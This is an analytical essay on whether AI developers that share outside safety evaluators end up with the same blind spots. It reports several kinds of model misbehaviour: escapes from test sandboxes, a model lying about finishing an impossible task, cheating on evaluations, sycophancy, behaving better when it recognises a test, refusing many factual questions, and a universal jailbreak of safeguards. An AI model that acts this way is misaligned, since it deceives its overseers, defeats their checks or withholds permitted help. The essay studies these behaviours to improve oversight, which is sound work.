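OpenAI and the UK institute both found that Astra is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. When that reasoning ran to roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments), OpenAI reported a success rate of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agreement that a problem exists is more convincing than agreement that it doesn't, because two evaluators with the same blind spot would both miss the problem.

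In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with misuse. It also found that every model it tested from either company, except OpenAI's o3, was to some degree sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

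Each company used tests that the other had not designed, which is a sensible way to look for blind spots. To show that it had found one, a company would need evidence that the other had tested for the flaw and missed it, but the published results mostly compare how often each model misbehaved. The sycophancy finding does show that competitors' models can have the same flaw at the same time, which is when a shared evaluator's blind spot would do the most damage.

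### Escapes from test environments

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment. The published accounts give only limited support for attributing both failures to a faulty evaluator or test that the competing companies shared, though sharing one would be expected to produce similar failures.

The Hugging Face incident arose in OpenAI's own work, while Anthropic's came to light in a test by an outside partner. Anthropic's summary doesn't name the partner, so readers can't check whether it also works for OpenAI. Nothing in either account suggests that a shared evaluator was the cause.

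OpenAI and Anthropic have both used the ExploitGym benchmark, Anthropic on Claude Opus 5. OpenAI says that difficult ExploitGym problems were central to the Hugging Face incident. A very hard or impossible problem may lead a capable model to look for a way around it, which is a risk for any developer that sets such problems. But there is no sign that ExploitGym contributed to Anthropic's incident. OpenAI responded to its own incident by tightening the isolation and monitoring of its models, which suggests that weak containment was at least part of the cause.

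Both companies had also assumed that the sandbox would contain the model. Nearly everyone who tests AI agents makes this assumption, since an agent needs tools and the tools have to run somewhere. The assumption can be wrong at several companies that share no evaluator, especially as models get better at finding weaknesses in software.

The timing of later tests is perhaps better evidence of a shared gap. OpenAI built its test with the planted targets after the Hugging Face incident, and the UK institute built a new test after models had attacked real open-source software projects. Cybersecurity tests mostly measure whether a model can complete an attack, and much less often what else it does along the way. Both evaluators added tests for the same behaviour only after real incidents, which suggests that they had paid it too little attention before. This is an inference, because they may have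 had earlier, unpublished tests.

Any of the hundreds of agents that took part in the Hugging Face incident might have acted as a safeguard by stopping or objecting, but Tieman and Markou note that refusals were rare. Near-identical agents tend to make the same judgement, so having hundreds of them added little protection.

### When a model recognises the test

The UK institute also noticed a pattern in earlier incidents in which models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, then went beyond their assigned task. They had mistaken the real world for a test. If a model instead correctly recognised a test and behaved better because of it, every evaluator could miss a flaw even if they shared no methods, software or staff, because the model itself would be the common cause.

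Models often recognise that they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Given these rates and the three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The UK institute also found that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation.

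OpenAI tried to make a test that models would find harder to recognise. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, left the conversations unchanged, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations.

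The simplest remedy is to discard every run where the model mentions a test. When OpenAI did this, Astra received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. So test recognition in the written reasoning does not explain why Astra did better. Filtering Apollo's samples the same way would leave about half at the highest setting and more at the lower one, and a flaw that occurs only when the model thinks it is unobserved would have plenty of chances to appear.

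This remedy works only if a model that recognises a test records this in its written reasoning. The UK institute estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Noticing that a web page looks fake is probably much easier than solving these problems. Evaluators that search the written reasoning for signs of recognition all assume that it will appear there, and this assumption is becoming less reliable as models improve.

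OpenAI also checked its simulation by showing GPT-5.6 Sol a real record and a simulated one and asking which was real. It picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. That is a good result, but GPT-5.6 Sol is older than Astra and mentions tests less often. If Astra detects clues that GPT-5.6 Sol misses, the check will overstate how convincing the simulation is to Astra.

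Recognizing a test can make a model look more dangerous as well as safer. If Astra attacked the UK institute's simulated targets because it had correctly worked out that they were fake, the test overstates the danger. The institute says it does not yet know how much this influenced Astra, and was running follow-up experiments. Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's planted targets could instead overstate its safety, because the model may have suspected a trap rather than respected the limits of the task. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning in that test was mostly about whether the task was meant to be impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the trap. That fits the explanation that Astra respected the task's limits, as long as it wrote down any suspicion it had.

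## Where evaluators differ from news contributors

Because a model that recognises a test can mislead unrelated evaluators, shared evaluators are only one possible source of common blind spots. The comparison with news media is an argument for taking that source seriously. It has four premises, the last of which should follow from the others:

1. Members who work for two organisations link those organisations.
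2. Linked organisations come to resemble each other in what they publish.
3. The pool of AI evaluators has the same structure as the pool of news contributors.
4. Developers that share evaluators therefore have safety findings with the same blind spots.

Editors choose contributors largely for their views, and contributors write to persuade readers. A developer brings in an evaluator to answer a question, such as whether a model can break into a company's network. The developer and evaluator agree beforehand on access terms, which cover what the evaluator may examine and for how long, and what it may publish.

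### What a shared evaluator carries

Shared evaluators link developers, but they can pass on less of what they learn than shared news contributors can. A columnist who learns something while writing for one magazine can usually use it in an article for the next, whereas evaluators often work under confidentiality agreements. METR's chief executive said in an interview that its work had been under such an agreement, so "we didn't have formal authorisation to alert anyone". The remark appears in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, a critical essay by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI.

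Confidentiality covers what an evaluator finds in a model, but the evaluator brings the same questions, software and habits to its next client. Suppose an evaluator discovers that one developer's model hides its abilities when asked to write code. It probably can't tell a second developer, even if the finding would correct a blind spot in that developer's testing. If the agreement allows, it can add a test for that behaviour to its standard set, and the second developer benefits without knowing why. But if the standard set has a gap, the second developer's model is tested with the same gap whatever the agreement says, because nobody can restrict a gap they don't know about.

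Credits are also weaker evidence of a link than bylines, because a byline normally identifies who wrote the article, while an evaluator's name on a report does not show who controlled the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which several countries' AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. A network built from the author list would treat all three countries alike, although a mistake in how Singapore or the United Kingdom ran the models could affect far more of the results than a mistake in Kenya's tasks.

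### Who writes the published account

The media studies compared articles that contributors had written themselves. The nearest equivalent in AI testing is the system card, which the developer writes. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) summarises in OpenAI's words what Apollo Research, Irregular and two government institutes found. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the assessing, who pays, what becomes public and how readers are led to interpret it.

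Developers do publish unwelcome findings. OpenAI's card includes Apollo's result that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model. But because developers write the cards, similarities between them are hard to interpret. Two cards may look alike because both companies follow the same writing conventions, and one evaluator may have missed the same flaw in both models even when the cards look quite different.

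A shared evaluator may also test different risks for each developer, as the UK AI Security Institute did for Anthropic and OpenAI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for a judgement on the whole system. Desai's company sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the White House accord of September 2026 does leave room for this problem. According to Desai, it defines neither who may assess a developer nor what independence requires.

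Evaluators are more likely to come to resemble one another by using a common method, which the government institutes are now building. Their international network finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, and the UK institute (AISI) expects it to make different evaluations easier to compare. The network also intends the guidance for private evaluators. It should spread good habits quickly, much as an audit firm's rulebook does. But if it leaves out an important kind of test, even evaluators that have never worked for the same developer could all miss that test.

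### No opposing camps

Hagar and colleagues found a cluster of right-leaning news outlets that rarely shared writers with other outlets. AI evaluation has no obvious counterpart, since no known group of evaluators works only for developers with one outlook. A conservative magazine risks losing readers if it publishes many left-wing columnists. Anthropic loses little by using an evaluator that also works for OpenAI, and its customers may find the two companies' results easier to compare.

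People do disagree about what evaluators' results mean. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht calls this the rabbit-duck problem, after the drawing that can look like either animal. When an evaluator reports that a model schemed under certain conditions, people who already fear such models see confirmation, while others point out that the evaluator set up the conditions. Both camps are reading the same finding, whereas the two clusters of news outlets published different articles by largely different people.

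Evaluators could divide by the kind of harm they study. Kalkar and colleagues complain that American plans for independent verification concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and give too little attention to everyday uses, such as screening job applicants. If frontier developers seldom invite specialists in hiring discrimination, they would all have the same blind spot, rather than forming two groups with different ones. Clustering, which shows which news outlets avoid each other's writers, would not reveal a kind of evaluator that all developers leave out.

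The pools of evaluators and news contributors are therefore alike in structure only in that both are shared. The political sorting that was the main finding about news has no clear counterpart among evaluators. The media studies also do not show that sharing alone causes resemblance. If developers' findings do have common blind spots, the explanation has to come from how evaluators work.

### How similar terms hide the same flaws

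Access terms can produce shared blind spots even when every developer uses a different evaluator. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often receive limited access, information and time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published a week after the Hugging Face breach, reports that some testers had only days with a model where they once had weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

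An evaluator with a small token budget can underestimate a model even if it runs its test perfectly. The UK's AISI let GPT-5.5 use up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a small cybersecurity task and up to 100 million for each simulated attack on a network, and the model's performance was still improving at those limits. AISI also reports, from work with Irregular, that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity.

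The number of attempts also affects whether an evaluator detects a capability. GPT-5.5 succeeded once in ten attempts at one of the institute's simulations, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. If its true success rate is 10%, an evaluator with time for only three attempts would see no success about 73% of the time, and one with time for ten would see none about 35% of the time.

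These limits become a common cause if several developers impose them. Suppose five developers each have a model with the same flaw, and each uses a different evaluator. One flaw in ten appears only in runs longer than all five developers allow, so no evaluator can find it. Each evaluator also misses 10% of the other flaws, independently of the rest. Then:

each evaluator's miss rate = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

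chance that all five miss = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.10

If the evaluators' misses were independent, the chance that all five missed the flaw would be 0.19⁵, or about 0.00025. The common limit on run length raises that chance to about 0.1, some 400 times as high, although the evaluators share no staff, questions or software. If one developer allowed longer runs, and its evaluator found 90% of the flaws that appear in them, the chance that all five miss would fall to about 0.01.

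Timing can have a similar effect. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has argued that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing. If every developer admits evaluators only shortly before release, the evaluators will all arrive too late to catch such harm. Cost also limits unrelated evaluators. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would need unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Few evaluators can afford many of them.

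The tests of GPT-5.5's safeguards show how several terms can combine. The UK institute looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards on many different requests. After six hours of expert work, it found one that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final ones worked. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks its other outside red-teamers had found and verified.

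As Transformer points out, the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. A configuration problem may well be an honest mistake, and it is different from refusing access. But OpenAI chose the release date, and no rule required it to wait for the institute to try again.

OpenAI also supplied the requests. That made little difference here, because the institute defeated the safeguards on all of them. If the safeguards had held, the result would have provided little evidence about dangerous requests that were not on OpenAI's list. In biology, some red-teamers used OpenAI's prompts and scoring rules, while others used rules written by experts but matched to OpenAI's classification of biological risks. All of them could miss a danger that was not in that classification.

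| Access term | What it can hide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A few days of testing | Behaviour that appears rarely | Some testers' time fell from weeks to days |
| Limited use of the model | Abilities that appear only in long runs | GPT-5.5 was still improving at the UK institute's token limits |
| Access only before release | Harm during training or internal use | Hobbhahn's objection to late testing |
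| Requests supplied by the developer | Dangers missing from its list | The UK institute's jailbreak test of GPT-5.5 |
| A test version unlike the final one | Weaknesses in the released safeguards | The configuration problem with GPT-5.5 |

Most of the agreements are private, so it is unclear how closely different developers' terms match. Axios does not name the companies behind the short windows and shared connections. Still, the complaints are common enough that evaluators have written minimum conditions for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, announced its standard at a launch event with speakers from METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, among others, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*.

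Under that standard, AEF-1, as Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator should at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally should have access to its internals. The evaluator should also have enough computing power to explore unexpected results, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how the findings are presented. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that the conditions also cover pay that depends on the result. These conditions give an evaluator grounds for turning down a bad agreement, but they do not oblige a developer to offer a better one.

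### Contracts, money and access

Freelance writers have contracts too, and an editor can set an article's subject, length and deadline, cut its most interesting paragraph or decline to publish it, so the contrast between contract and persuasion is not sharp. But a writer can usually take a rejected article to another outlet, while an evaluator can't offer Anthropic a confidential finding about OpenAI's model. Anyone can also dispute a published article, whereas outsiders can't dispute a test whose details they have never seen.

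Some evaluators also take no money from developers. Kalkar and colleagues write that a developer usually either invites an evaluator or commissions and pays one. Payment creates a conflict of interest. An invitation avoids that conflict, but the developer still sets the terms and may restrict what the evaluator reports. METR takes no pay for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and computing power, according to *METR*, a profile by idvorkin on a personal website.

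AI companies can influence evaluators they don't pay, because evaluators depend on them for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". Chan attributes the short testing windows and limited connections to this dependence. The essay by ControlAI's adviser reports that insiders say they cannot publicly oppose AI companies without losing access. Those insiders are anonymous, so readers can't check how widespread the fear is.

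Adan and colleagues distinguish control over a test's design from control over the resources needed to run it. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources never had more than partial independence. Few of those projects resemble a pre-release test at OpenAI, but METR is in a similar position in one respect, because it can write any test it likes but needs a developer's permission to run it on an unreleased model.

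This kind of pressure may affect what an evaluator reports more than what it finds. But over time, evaluators might stop looking for problems that would annoy the developers. If the same few companies control everyone's access, even unrelated evaluators could learn to avoid the same questions.

Better terms would help with some of this. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026), but free access doesn't settle who chooses the scope. Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices can see much more, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions already exist over what they may publish. Charnock and colleagues want agreements for such work to guarantee evaluators the same access as the developer's senior researchers. They also warn that evaluators lose independence if the developer has too much control over the evaluators'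 notes and records.

### Government institutes

Government institutes are the strongest counterexample to the picture of evaluators as contractors, because developers do not hire them. In September 2026, AISI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It has also reported that it finds models cheating in all its cybersecurity evaluations, and it published an account of one of its own tests in which AI agents took action against real people and organisations. An evaluator that only wanted to please developers or protect its own reputation would probably have disclosed less.

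Even so, the UK institute describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. It has signed partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whose models it may need to criticise. It needs their cooperation, though not their money, to test models before release.

The American institute's independence from its own government is in doubt. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, according to the same report, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

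In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that staff at the US AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

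Neither report shows that anyone changed a finding. But the centre tests models from several developers, so one political decision could keep findings about all of them from the public. The centre's staff would still know the findings, so this would not be a shared blind spot, although customers would be just as uninformed. If White House officials also decided which dangers the centre should look for, they could create real blind spots, because staff would never run some tests.

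### When evaluators persuade

Evaluators also persuade, because their choice of what to test influences which dangers developers and lawmakers take seriously. Kalkar and colleagues think lawmakers should set the criteria for which systems need verification, because independent verifiers should not decide alone which risks deserve regulation. The UK institute also openly tries to influence developers. In October 2026, it published its view of the technical practices that frontier companies most urgently need.

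Leicht argues that evaluators also get more attention for some results than for others. A finding that a model has a frightening new ability spreads quickly in the press and on social media, while a careful estimate of how often the model would use it does not. Developers may welcome the first kind of finding, because a dangerous model also sounds powerful. They can encourage such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in system cards. The essay is old for this field, but the incentive it describes is not specific to o1.

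The contrast between evaluators and persuasive writers is therefore weaker than it seems, but this does not reduce the risk of shared blind spots. Readers can compare a columnist's opinion with others, often on the same page. A list of important AI risks may have few alternatives once developers, funders and governments have accepted it, and these groups would then all neglect whatever it leaves out.

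### Whom evaluation serves

Some critics think outside evaluation mainly helps developers. The essay by ControlAI's adviser argues that tests for dangerous abilities make sense only if the law stops companies from building or releasing dangerous models. Without such a law, evaluators put the burden on the public to prove a model dangerous, when the company should have to prove it safe. Charities and taxpayers also pay for testing that companies receive for free. The essay warns that evaluators with the same culture as developers will "care about the same failure modes and test for the same things", which in effect predicts correlated blind spots.

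In replies below the essay, defenders of evaluation object that relevant laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York, and that evaluators helped bring them about. They add that lawmakers can more easily require a test that someone has already developed. One defender compares evaluators' personal ties to AI developers with those in finance, where regulators often recruit from the industry because few other people understand it, and suggests judging evaluators by what they do. The essay's author answers that outsiders cannot see everything evaluators do, so these ties are still useful evidence.

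The defenders are right that the law has changed, but the Illinois audit rule, for example, does not require any model to pass a test before release. The critic also says, cautiously, that no outside evaluation has ever blocked or delayed a model. Evaluators have had smaller effects. For instance, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK institute broke them, though it could have chosen not to.

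The simplest defence of outside testing is that the alternative is worse. According to Princeton CITP, Rumman Chowdhury said at a Princeton workshop that companies otherwise "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Chowdhury also co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, which criticises the terms under which outsiders work today. These positions are compatible, because partly shared blind spots make outside testing less valuable but not worthless.

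### One evaluator, two clients

A thought experiment can distinguish blind spots caused by an evaluator's methods from those caused by its client. Suppose an evaluator has 300 cybersecurity tasks and an AI grader to score the results. A developer hires it to test a new AI model before release. Later, a regulator hires the same staff to run the same tasks on the same model.

| Reason for missing a flaw | Developer as client | Regulator as client |
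|---|---|---|
| The tasks leave out a type of attack | Missed | Missed |
| The grading model does not recognise the harm | Missed | Missed |
| The model recognises the test and behaves well | Missed | Missed |
| The flaw appears only in runs longer than the limit | Missed | Found if the regulator secures longer runs |
| The flaw is only in the released version | Missed if the evaluator gets an earlier version | Found if the regulator secures the released version |

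The regulator would also learn of a flaw that the developer might have left out of its system card, though the public might still not hear about it.

A regulator can secure better access only if it has the power to demand it, as the European Commission does. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, a provider must give the Commission access to a general-purpose model when it requests it. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for failing to comply. Detailed rules are to govern how independent experts take part. The Future of Life Institute (2026) commented on a draft that would let the Commission make developers switch off logging during its evaluations. That could matter for later tests, because a developer that kept a record of the questions could fix those particular failures without fixing similar ones.

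The regulator would have its own limits. It can only test for risks the law covers, and it has to decide who counts as a suitable evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that its AI Office was still asking experts in June 2026 how independent outside evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have.

Developers and governments may also end up relying on one set of tests. Scale AI announced that it would develop tests with the American centre, then called the AI Safety Institute. Developers could choose to have their models tested once and share the results with a network of government institutes. This would save everyone effort, but everyone relying on the results would have the same blind spots.

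Changing the client could replace one common cause with another. In the example of five developers with different evaluators and the same limit on long runs, each evaluator missed 19% of flaws, and the chance that all five missed the same flaw was about 10%. Suppose a regulator removes the limit but sends all five developers one evaluator, whose procedure can never find 10% of flaws but always finds the rest. Each developer's miss rate falls from 19% to 10%, but the chance that all five miss the same flaw is still 10%.

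## How shared blind spots can be measured and reduced

To choose between arrangements that each have a common cause of failure, a developer or regulator needs to know how many flaws none of the evaluators find. They could try to estimate this from how far the evaluators' findings overlap, using a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count the marked fish in a second catch.

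Suppose evaluator A finds 30 flaws in a model, evaluator B finds 24, and 18 flaws are on both lists. A has found 18 of B's 24 flaws, or 75%. If A finds 75% of all flaws, its 30 must be 75% of the total:

estimated total = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the two evaluators have found 36 different flaws, so only four seem to remain. But their lists, and therefore the estimate, would be exactly the same if the model had 100 flaws, 60 of which neither evaluator's procedure could detect.

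| | Estimated from the overlap | True |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the model | 40 | 100 |
| A's miss rate | 25% | 70% |
| B's miss rate | 40% | 76% |
| Flaws that both miss | 10% | 64% |
| Correlation between their misses | 0 | 0.55 |

The formula assumes that A is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not B finds it, so the estimated correlation is zero whatever the evidence. Adding a third evaluator would not reveal the 60 flaws if that evaluator cannot detect them either.

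A small overlap can mislead too. If A concentrates on cyberattacks and B on biology, their lists might have only six flaws in common. The formula would then estimate a total of 120 flaws, even if the 48 they had found between them were the only ones.

Data on AI systems that search software for security flaws show how large the error can be. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports two runs of the same search with each of 24 model configurations. In the most consistent case, 83% of the confirmed flaws found in either run turned up in both. If the two runs found equally many, capture-recapture would estimate that they had together found about 99% of the flaws. But all the configurations together found 265 flaws, and the best one found 160, or 60%. Agreement between repeated runs mostly showed that a model was consistent. The true total may be higher than 265, which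 counts only the flaws that at least one model found.

*QuiLL* (2025) avoided this problem by testing models on software flaws that were already public. The models largely recognised the same flaws, and there were several others that no model explained correctly. The researchers could detect these shared misses only because they had a list of the right answers.

### Planting known flaws

An organiser can create a list of known flaws by training several AI models to misbehave in chosen ways. The organiser can then mix these models with sound ones, ask each evaluator to test them all, and count how often two evaluators miss the same flaw.

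*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent exercise of this kind, compared testing methods using the same AI investigator throughout. The researchers trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour to some models with example conversations and to others with documents that described it, then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

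The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools and repeated each test 16 times per model. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool has a helper model write many fragments of plain text for the model being tested to continue, outside the usual chat format.

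Different tools also missed different flaws. One set gave the investigator the results of tests by Petri, the software that simulates situations for a model. Petri lowered the overall success rate slightly, to 30.9%, but the results for two behaviours moved in opposite directions:

| Hidden behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with chat and Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
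| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Evaluators can use these counts to decide whether to repeat a test or replace it. Suppose runs on the same behaviour succeed or fail independently. Averaged over the two behaviours, two chat runs would both miss about 27% of the time, because both would usually miss the first behaviour. A chat run and a Petri run would both miss about 15% of the time. Two Petri runs would do about as well, because Petri's misses are spread more evenly between the behaviours and are therefore easier to remove by repetition. An evaluator that relied on chat would gain a lot from a partner that used Petri, while one that already used Petri could do about as well by running it again. The gain on a typical flaw may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues highlighted these two behaviours for how much they differed.

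The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the flaw was planted in the model. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator's score on planted flaws is therefore a poor guide to how often it misses natural ones, unless the organiser plants the flaws in several ways. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that flaws planted through narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training.

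Planting can also introduce behaviours that the researchers did not intend. An error in the training data made some of the first models write the user's next message after their own reply. An evaluator who accurately reported this would have been marked wrong because it was not in the answer key. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and ran the experiments again.

Human auditors also miss planted flaws. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 104 audits by 25 auditors, who together missed 16 of 33 planted flaws entirely. Pooling their audits helped, but it didn't reveal those 16 flaws.

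Such exercises need many planted flaws to give precise answers. If two evaluators between them found all 14 behaviours, their true rate of joint misses could still be as high as 19%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 planted flaws with no joint misses, which would be expensive with human testers. In the final exercise of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team was allowed 240 person-hours to examine five models. The study included harmless decoys to count false alarms, but with one team and ten models in all, it could not estimate detection rates reliably.

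Organisers can also only plant flaws that somebody has thought of, so they will probably miss any kind of harm that everyone in the field overlooks. People from other fields could help by proposing flaws to plant, which requires less technical skill than testing a frontier model.

### Repeating the work and looking back

An unrelated team can also repeat an evaluator's work by writing its own tests and analysis for the same question. This can expose mistakes that readers of the finished report cannot see. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe how hidden details of software can produce an audit's conclusion. None of their own results for two models on five safety benchmarks met their standard for confirmatory evidence.

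The second team does not always have to be very different from the first. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the lead analyst, an AI model, read only part of the records before making a central claim that the control condition was clean. A separate session of the same model family overturned that claim. A model from another family later repeated two main analyses and agreed with one set of values 99.59% of the time. A similar reviewer can catch a slip like the partial reading but is less likely to catch a mistaken idea that both reviewers hold.

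A second evaluator can become less reliable if it sees the first one's results. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) asked AI auditors to check the work of other AI agents for defects. In 7,996 sound cases where the agents had reported nothing wrong, the auditors raised no false alarms. But when an agent had wrongly reported a defect in sound work, the auditors blamed an innocent party in 34% of cases in one set-up and 63% in another. A second evaluator should therefore finish its own work before reading the first one's report.

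Past reports can also help reveal shared blind spots. Whenever someone finds a serious flaw in a model after release, a reviewer could ask every evaluator of that model whether its task covered the flaw, whether the version it received had the flaw, and what it reported. A miss is evidence of a blind spot only if the evaluator had a fair chance to find the flaw. The reviewer could then check whether the same evaluator, benchmark or grading model recurs among the misses.

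OpenAI did something similar with its own records after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the company used lessons from the incident to improve a monitor of the models' written reasoning, then applied the improved monitor to earlier training. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible. This review worked because OpenAI had kept the records and knew what to look for.

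This check covers only flaws that are eventually discovered, perhaps only after they have done harm. It also requires evaluators to disclose what they tested, which their confidentiality agreements may forbid. But it is the only one of the three checks that uses flaws nobody chose in advance.

Evaluators also change their tools. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) points out that evaluators may find fewer failures because the auditing tool changed rather than because the model improved. Running each new version of a tool on the same set of planted flaws would help to distinguish these causes.

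### Grading an auditor's independence

Measuring joint misses takes time, so it would be useful to predict them from how an evaluator works. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three axes:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | AI components shared with the system | Who could alter the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people or system under review | Same model, tools and safeguards | The AI agent itself |
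| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, some shared tools | The operator or provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the developer pays | Different model family, company and tools | A provider that fabricates records before committing them |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No trained components in common | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

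The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the developer's own model to review records that the agent wrote about itself, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the audit gets 0 overall. If the developer or the auditor keeps its AI components secret, the second grade cannot exceed 1. That rule would affect much current testing, since developers and evaluators often do not name their grading models.

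Ghanem and Al-Bander use these grades to estimate how many flaws an audit would catch and report. They estimate that an in-house team whose AI reviewer comes from the same model family as the system would catch and report 5.9% of the flaws the system missed, counting only those that leave a record in ordinary logs.

The 5.9% figure depends on assumptions, and reasonable changes to the two main ones move it anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that any reviewer misses 10% of faults and that 90% of a same-family reviewer's misses have a common cause. They also assume that the share of caught faults a team reports ranges from 60% for in-house teams to 100% for auditors appointed by a third party. For reviewers from different model families, they use a common-cause share of 46%, taken from a study in which nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Those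 judges scored generated text rather than performing audits. The lowest common-cause share, 5%, comes from an engineering standard.

The paper's figures show that the overall grade can also rank audits wrongly. An in-house team with top grades on the other two axes gets a 1 overall and catches 51.6% in the worst case. An audit with a 2 on every axis ranks higher but catches only 45.8%. Readers therefore need the grades on all three axes.

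The scheme compares an auditor with the system under review, but two evaluators can each share nothing with that system and still share a grading model with each other. To measure shared blind spots, the scheme would need to compare evaluators with each other, which it could do using the same list of components. Even then, the grades would not cover the choice of questions, which Ghanem and Al-Bander treat separately. They propose testing their predictions by giving planted faults to groups of three or more reviewers, since results from pairs cannot isolate a common cause.

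### Changing who tests

The most direct remedy is to have two evaluators for each risk. Its value depends on the second evaluator having different weaknesses from the first, which planted flaws can help identify. Using two evaluators roughly doubles the fees and the developer's own staff time, and usually raises more false alarms. There may also not be enough evaluators for every developer to have two. It seems sensible to begin with risks where the same flaw in several models would do the most damage.

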